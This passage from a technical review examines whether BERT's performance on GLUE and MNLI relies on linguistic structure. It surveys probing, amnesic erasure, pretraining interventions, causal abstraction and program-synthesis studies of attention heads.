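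GPT-2 fits this pattern less well. It handled only one of the four kinds of HANS example well enough to study, the kind with "if" clauses. On those examples, sparser subnetworks averaged 33.9% accuracy, against 26.9% for denser ones, and removing a recurring head could raise or lower accuracy by more than 10 points. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts for rejecting entailment. They warn against assuming that much larger models generalise in the same way.

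Some evidence suggests that heads with grammatical functions help a newer model on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on heads in Gemma 3 1B that process filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "what" and "ate" in "I know what she ate". Multiplying their outputs by 1.5 raised HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying them by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. These changes are small, and the model barely beats guessing. No comparable test exists for the heads that BERT adds to its core, so it is unclear whether those heads track grammar or use some other cue to word order.

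A recurring component may also be one that any task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified important heads and MLPs for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five newer language models. With one scoring method, removing the components chosen for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing those chosen for another task. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The overlap between BERT's MNLI and QQP heads could therefore reflect general processing, at least for the heads that attend to neighbouring tokens and separators.

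In one of those models, Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that were important for all six tasks were MLPs. Bhaskar and colleagues' search kept all 12 of BERT's MLPs, so they are also in every subnetwork. The study describes what the nine heads attend to, but not what any of the MLPs compute.

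## Do interventions show that BERT relies on linguistic structure?

Most of the heads that recur in BERT's MNLI subnetworks match words or attend to neighbouring and special tokens, but the grammar that probes recover from BERT's vectors could still affect its answers. Researchers have tested this by changing the vectors or BERT's training and checking what else changes. Several of these interventions act on whole vectors rather than single heads, so they can also detect grammar spread across many components, a possibility that Prasanna and colleagues left open.

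### Information that a task doesn't need

A probe can recover a property from a model even if the property is useless for the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with special versions of MNLI. One version kept only pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model choose a label. Another had only singular subjects, and a third had only singular objects. The researchers trained BiLSTMs and a model that adds up word vectors on each version, and trained the same kinds of models on equally many ordinary MNLI pairs. They then probed the models' sentence vectors.

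The restriction made almost no difference. When a BiLSTM that averages its vectors was trained only on past-tense pairs, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing gives 50%. For subject number, the accuracies were 78.8% and 79.5%.

Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the BiLSTM on all of MNLI but started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A model can also retain some irrelevant information without pretraining. In an artificial task, the label depended only on the first letters of two strings, and a random half of the strings contained the letter "c". A probe could identify the strings containing "c" with accuracy well above chance.

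The restriction was imperfect, because the rules for sorting sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time. The study also didn't test BERT. But BERT starts fine-tuning with far more pretrained knowledge than these models had at the start, so any syntax a probe detects in a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews may just be left over from pretraining.

### Erasing a property from the vectors

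If BERT uses a property, erasing it should make BERT worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties with the help of linear probes. Such a probe scores a vector $h$ by computing $w^\top h$, where $w$ is the direction it has learned. Removing that direction gives

$$h'=h-\frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$$

For example, if $w=(1,1)$ and $h=(3,1)$, then $h'=(1,-1)$. The probe now gives every vector a score of zero, so it can't distinguish between them. A new probe might still find the property in another direction, so they kept training probes and removing directions until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

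They applied this to the final vectors of pretrained BERT-base and measured how often the model still predicted a hidden word correctly. Any large change to the vectors could lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Before | After | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
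| Dependency labels (41 types) | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine parts of speech (45) | 675 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse parts of speech (12) | 240 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities (19) | 95 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

For parts of speech and named entities, erasing the property did much more harm than erasing random directions. The result for dependency labels is uninformative because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions, even random ones, can erase everything.

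Erasing coarse part-of-speech information mainly reduced BERT's accuracy on function words. Accuracy dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". One would expect such errors if BERT had lost information about what kind of word belongs in the gap.

Phrase boundaries illustrate the difference between information being present in BERT and BERT using it. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 86% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the same answer, yet erasing this information barely affected word prediction. Erasing it from the middle layers did more harm, so BERT may have used it earlier. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much erasing it hurt word prediction, but this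 is weak evidence because they tested only six properties.

As a further check, they gave BERT back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. With coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66%, higher than before the erasure. This test is lenient, because knowing a hidden word's part of speech is already a strong hint. With dependency labels, accuracy rose only to 20%.

### A narrower erasure

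*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with methods that remove fewer directions. For each label, mean projection removes the direction between the average vector of the words with that label and the average vector of all other words. It therefore removes 41 directions for dependency labels, while the original method removed 779 in the paper's rerun. LEACE also removes few directions, and it mathematically guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property.

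The table gives BERT's accuracy at reproducing words it can see, which is normally 94.1%. The accuracy after removing the same number of random directions is in parentheses.

| Property removed | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

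With the original method, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With the narrower methods, random removal had almost no effect, while targeted removal lowered accuracy for all three. So BERT does use information tied to grammatical roles when it predicts words. But erasing dependency labels with the narrower methods lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with the 87 points Elazar and colleagues had reported for visible words. Most of that 87-point drop probably came from removing too much information.

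Which layer matters most depends on the task. When BERT could see the word it was predicting, erasing coarse part-of-speech information harmed its predictions most in layer 11, though Tenney and colleagues' probes had located this information in early layers. *LEACE* (2023) also reports that the effect is concentrated in layer 11. For hidden words, Elazar and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 3 and in layer 12. Since hiding the word changes which layers matter this much, we can't infer from word-prediction results which layers a GLUE task relies on.

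None of these erasure experiments used GLUE. Choosing between "a" and "final" requires grammar, but labelling a film review may not. One could apply the same method to BERT fine-tuned on each GLUE task, erasing dependency labels at every layer and comparing the drop in score with the drop from random removal. Linear erasure would still miss grammatical information that BERT encodes nonlinearly.

### Pretraining BERT without syntactic attention

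A fine-tuned model may also depend on something during training that it no longer needs afterwards. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, therefore intervened on pretraining itself and then measured GLUE. (This is not the group led by another Chen that studied lottery tickets in BERT.)

"Sudden Drops in the Loss" pretrained BERT-base from random weights with three seeds. At each checkpoint, it picked the best attention head for every grammatical relation, as Clark and colleagues had done, and measured how many words these heads correctly linked to their syntactic parents. This number stayed low at first, then jumped abruptly. At about the same time, between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the loss on hidden words fell steeply. Scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the acceptable sentence in a pair, began rising sharply soon afterwards.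 When the checkpoints were fine-tuned on GLUE, scores on most tasks also jumped around the point in pretraining when the grammatical heads appeared.

This order suggests that BERT needs the heads to judge grammar, but other things change during pretraining too. Across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seed, those with better grammatical heads were no better at BLiMP. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the heads directly, by adding a term to the pretraining loss:

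$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\Big(\max_{h}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}+\max_{h}\alpha^{(h)}_{ji}\Big)$$

The sum covers all pairs of words in a direct grammatical relation. For each pair, the maximum is the strongest attention from one word to the other in any head of any layer. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention, so training discourages strong attention between related words in every head. A negative $\lambda$ rewards it, and only one head per pair needs to attend strongly.

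The table gives the loss on hidden words (lower is better) and the average scores on GLUE and BLiMP. Guessing on BLiMP scores 0.50.

| Syntactic attention | Steps | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted | 100,000 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed | 100,000 | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
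| Unchanged | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted | 300,000 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed | 300,000 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

At 100,000 steps, suppression lowered both GLUE and BLiMP scores. It also made BERT worse at predicting words, so GLUE may have fallen because the model was worse overall, not because GLUE depends on grammatical heads. A fairer comparison matches the models by loss. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed model had almost the same loss as the unchanged model had after 100,000 (1.76 and 1.77). Their GLUE scores were also close (0.73 and 0.74), but the suppressed model scored 0.62 on BLiMP and the unchanged one 0.74.

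This is some of the most direct evidence that BERT can do well on GLUE overall without strong grammatical heads. But the two models compared had different amounts of training, and the 12-point BLiMP gap is only about twice its standard error.

The GLUE average could also hide a loss on CoLA. If one of the eight tasks accounted for the entire one-point difference, its score would have dropped by about 8 points.

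Promoting syntactic attention lowered BERT's GLUE score by 11 to 15 points, even though the model did as well as the unchanged one on grammar tests, or slightly better. Its loss was also much worse, so the extra syntactic attention probably left less room for the other things BERT has to learn. The lower GLUE score therefore doesn't show that grammar harms GLUE performance.

Briefly suppressing syntactic attention gave a small early advantage in loss, which had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that BERT first learns another strategy, based on associations with more distant words, which competes with syntactic attention. When they suppressed syntactic attention for much longer, the jump in grammatical heads weakened and eventually stopped appearing. Models did worst when the suppression ended around step 6,000, just as the other strategy was emerging.

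The penalty may affect more than grammar. Grammatically related words are often adjacent, so it also discourages attention to nearby words, and the suppressed model did attend less to them. This could explain part of the drop on BLiMP. BERT could also pass grammatical information between words in weaker or less direct ways that the penalty doesn't prevent, which may be why the suppressed model still scored above chance on BLiMP.

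Training was also short. Chen and colleagues analysed only the first 300,000 of a planned million steps, because longer runs often became unstable. (With 256 passages of 512 tokens per step, 100,000 steps cover about 13 billion tokens. The paper's figure of 13 million appears to be a slip.)

### Swapping information between inputs

Erasing information or suppressing heads tests whether BERT's performance drops. Swapping information between two inputs is a stricter test, because the hypothesis must predict the exact answer BERT gives after the swap.

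Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one place inside it holds the sum of the first two. Give it 1, 2 and 3, but replace the contents of that place with what the network computes there for 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In general, if $C$ is a simple algorithm with an intermediate step $S$, and $N$ is a network with a location $L$, then $L$ plays the role of $S$ if

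$$C^{\,S\leftarrow a'}(a)=N^{\,L\leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for all inputs $a$ and $a'$. The arrow means that the value comes from processing $a'$ instead of $a$. When this holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, applied such interventions to a small inference problem. In their dataset, MoNLI, the two sentences in each example differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "The people are not playing instruments". An algorithm can solve all of MoNLI by comparing the two words and reversing the result if there is negation.

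Models trained on general inference datasets failed systematically on the examples with negation. BERT learned to handle them when fine-tuned on MoNLI, and the interventions suggested that it then partly followed the algorithm. BERT therefore uses this linguistic structure only if its training data require it.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used harder sentence pairs, such as "Every baker eats no bread" and "No angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The algorithm for this task compares corresponding words, combines the results into relations between phrases, and combines those into a relation between the whole sentences. BERT-base reached 88.5% accuracy on new examples, compared with 46.3% for a BiLSTM.

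For each phrase, they took 1,000 examples that BERT labelled correctly and swapped BERT's vectors between every ordered pair, making a million swaps for each location they tried. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. For almost every step of the algorithm, this group contained a significant share of the examples. The groups were much smaller for the BiLSTM. The relation between the two objects, for instance, best matched a single vector in layer 4, at the position of the adjective before the first sentence's object.

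A probe could read this relation at nearly every location tested, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted at only a few. The probes alone would have been very misleading about where BERT uses the information.

The match with the algorithm was partial, and training encouraged it, since Geiger and colleagues had also trained BERT on the correct relation for each pair of phrases. Without those extra labels, accuracy on new examples fell to 54.5%. The researchers tested one step of the algorithm at a time, so the results don't show that BERT carries out the whole algorithm. GLUE provides only the final label, so training on it does much less to encourage such steps.

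### Structure that no neuron holds alone

These swaps replaced whole vectors. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looked for smaller structures within a vector, without assuming that each occupies its own set of neurons.

Their example is a network that outputs "true" only if two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It has two neurons, with values

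$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1+h_2>1.8$. Take the inputs (0, 1) and swap in $h_1$ from the inputs (1, 1). If $h_1$ held the first input, the answer should become "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it stays "false". Each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair of values by 20 degrees separates them again, and swapping the first rotated value gives the right answer every time.

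Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation for a real network by gradient descent. If $R$ is the rotation and $\Pi$ keeps only the chosen rotated dimensions, the new vector is

$$h'=R^{\top}\big((I-\Pi)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+\Pi\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The search adjusts $R$ so that the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

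Geiger and colleagues applied this to a BERT-base that solved MoNLI perfectly. In layer 9, they found one part of the classification token's vector that behaved like a variable for whether there is a negation, and another that behaved like a variable for whether the first word entails the second. Swapping these parts between inputs gave the predicted answer every time. When they swapped the sets of whole neurons closest to the rotated dimensions, only 51% of the swaps gave the predicted answer.

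BERT can therefore follow a linguistic rule even if no single neuron has an interpretable role in it. Looking up the function of each head that survives pruning can't reveal how BERT follows the rule, because many heads and MLPs may contribute.

Even a perfect match can be misleading. A further search split the part of the vector that seemed to hold the entailment relation into two smaller parts, one for each word, and up to 98% of swaps then gave the predicted output. So this part mostly stores "taxi" and "car", and BERT computes their relation later. The search is also flexible enough to find rotations that raise the match above chance in untrained networks with very large hidden layers. And the reported matches for BERT come from the same swaps that the search trained on.

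### Separate modules and rival explanations

Learned masks are another way to find functions that involve many components. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) searched a pretrained model for a subset of its weights that could do a linguistic task. Compared with an ordinary probe with a hidden layer, these subnetworks did better on pretrained models and worse on randomly initialized ones, so they were less likely to have learned the task from scratch. Simpler tasks relied on lower layers. The subnetworks measure what a model contains better than ordinary probes do, but they don't show what the model uses on another task.

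In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) came closer to testing what models use. They trained vision and language models on tasks that combine two simpler skills, found a subnetwork for one skill, and removed it. Often the model lost that skill but kept the other. If BERT handled grammar in such a subnetwork on a GLUE task, removing it should hurt performance mainly on the examples that need grammar.

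However, finding one subnetwork that fits doesn't rule out others. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list every possible explanation. They found that several subnetworks could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single subnetwork could have several interpretations. Starting with an algorithm and searching the network for a match had the same problem, because different algorithms fitted the same network. Both the pruning hypothesis, which starts with a subnetwork, and causal abstraction, which starts with an algorithm, are therefore open to this objection.

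BERT is too large for such a complete search, but Bhaskar and colleagues' masks show the same kind of ambiguity. They select different subnetworks that share a stable core of nine heads. An explanation of BERT's score is safer if it relies on what all good subnetworks have in common.

### Replacing heads with programs

If an attention head has a clear function, it should be possible to write that function down and use it in place of the head. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model examples of a head's attention maps on simple stories, and it wrote a Python program to predict the map from the text alone. The programs could use standard tools for analysing grammar. For each head, the researchers then chose the best program from all those written for that head's model.

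They scored a program's map $\hat A$ against the real map $A$ by their overlap:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

The weights in each row add up to one, so a score of 69% means that about 82% of the attention goes to the same places in both maps.

The study covers BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. BERT's attention heads were the hardest to describe, and most had low scores. The few programs that fit well tended to be based on position or grammar. Hayes and colleagues suggest that BERT's attention is more complex because each token can attend in both directions, while tokens in the other models can't attend to later ones.

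They report results for replacing heads with programs only in the other three models, although one sentence in the paper mentions all four. Starting with the heads that the programs fit best, they could replace 30-40% of the heads without a significant loss on six question-answering tests. But deleting the same heads did about as well until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the heads that are easiest to describe mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. A program that fits a head well is therefore weak evidence that the head matters.

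In BERT, the most useful heads to test this way would be those that match words between two sentences. One could replace each head's attention pattern with a program that attends to the same word in the other sentence, then measure accuracy on MNLI and HANS. If accuracy stayed about the same on both, word matching would be a sufficient description of where those heads attend. The test wouldn't show what information the heads pass on, because the rest of each head would be unchanged.

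MLPs have no attention maps, so they need a different approach. If most of the 36,864 neurons in BERT-base's MLPs each have one main function, researchers could label them and then switch off the grammatical ones to see which GLUE answers change.
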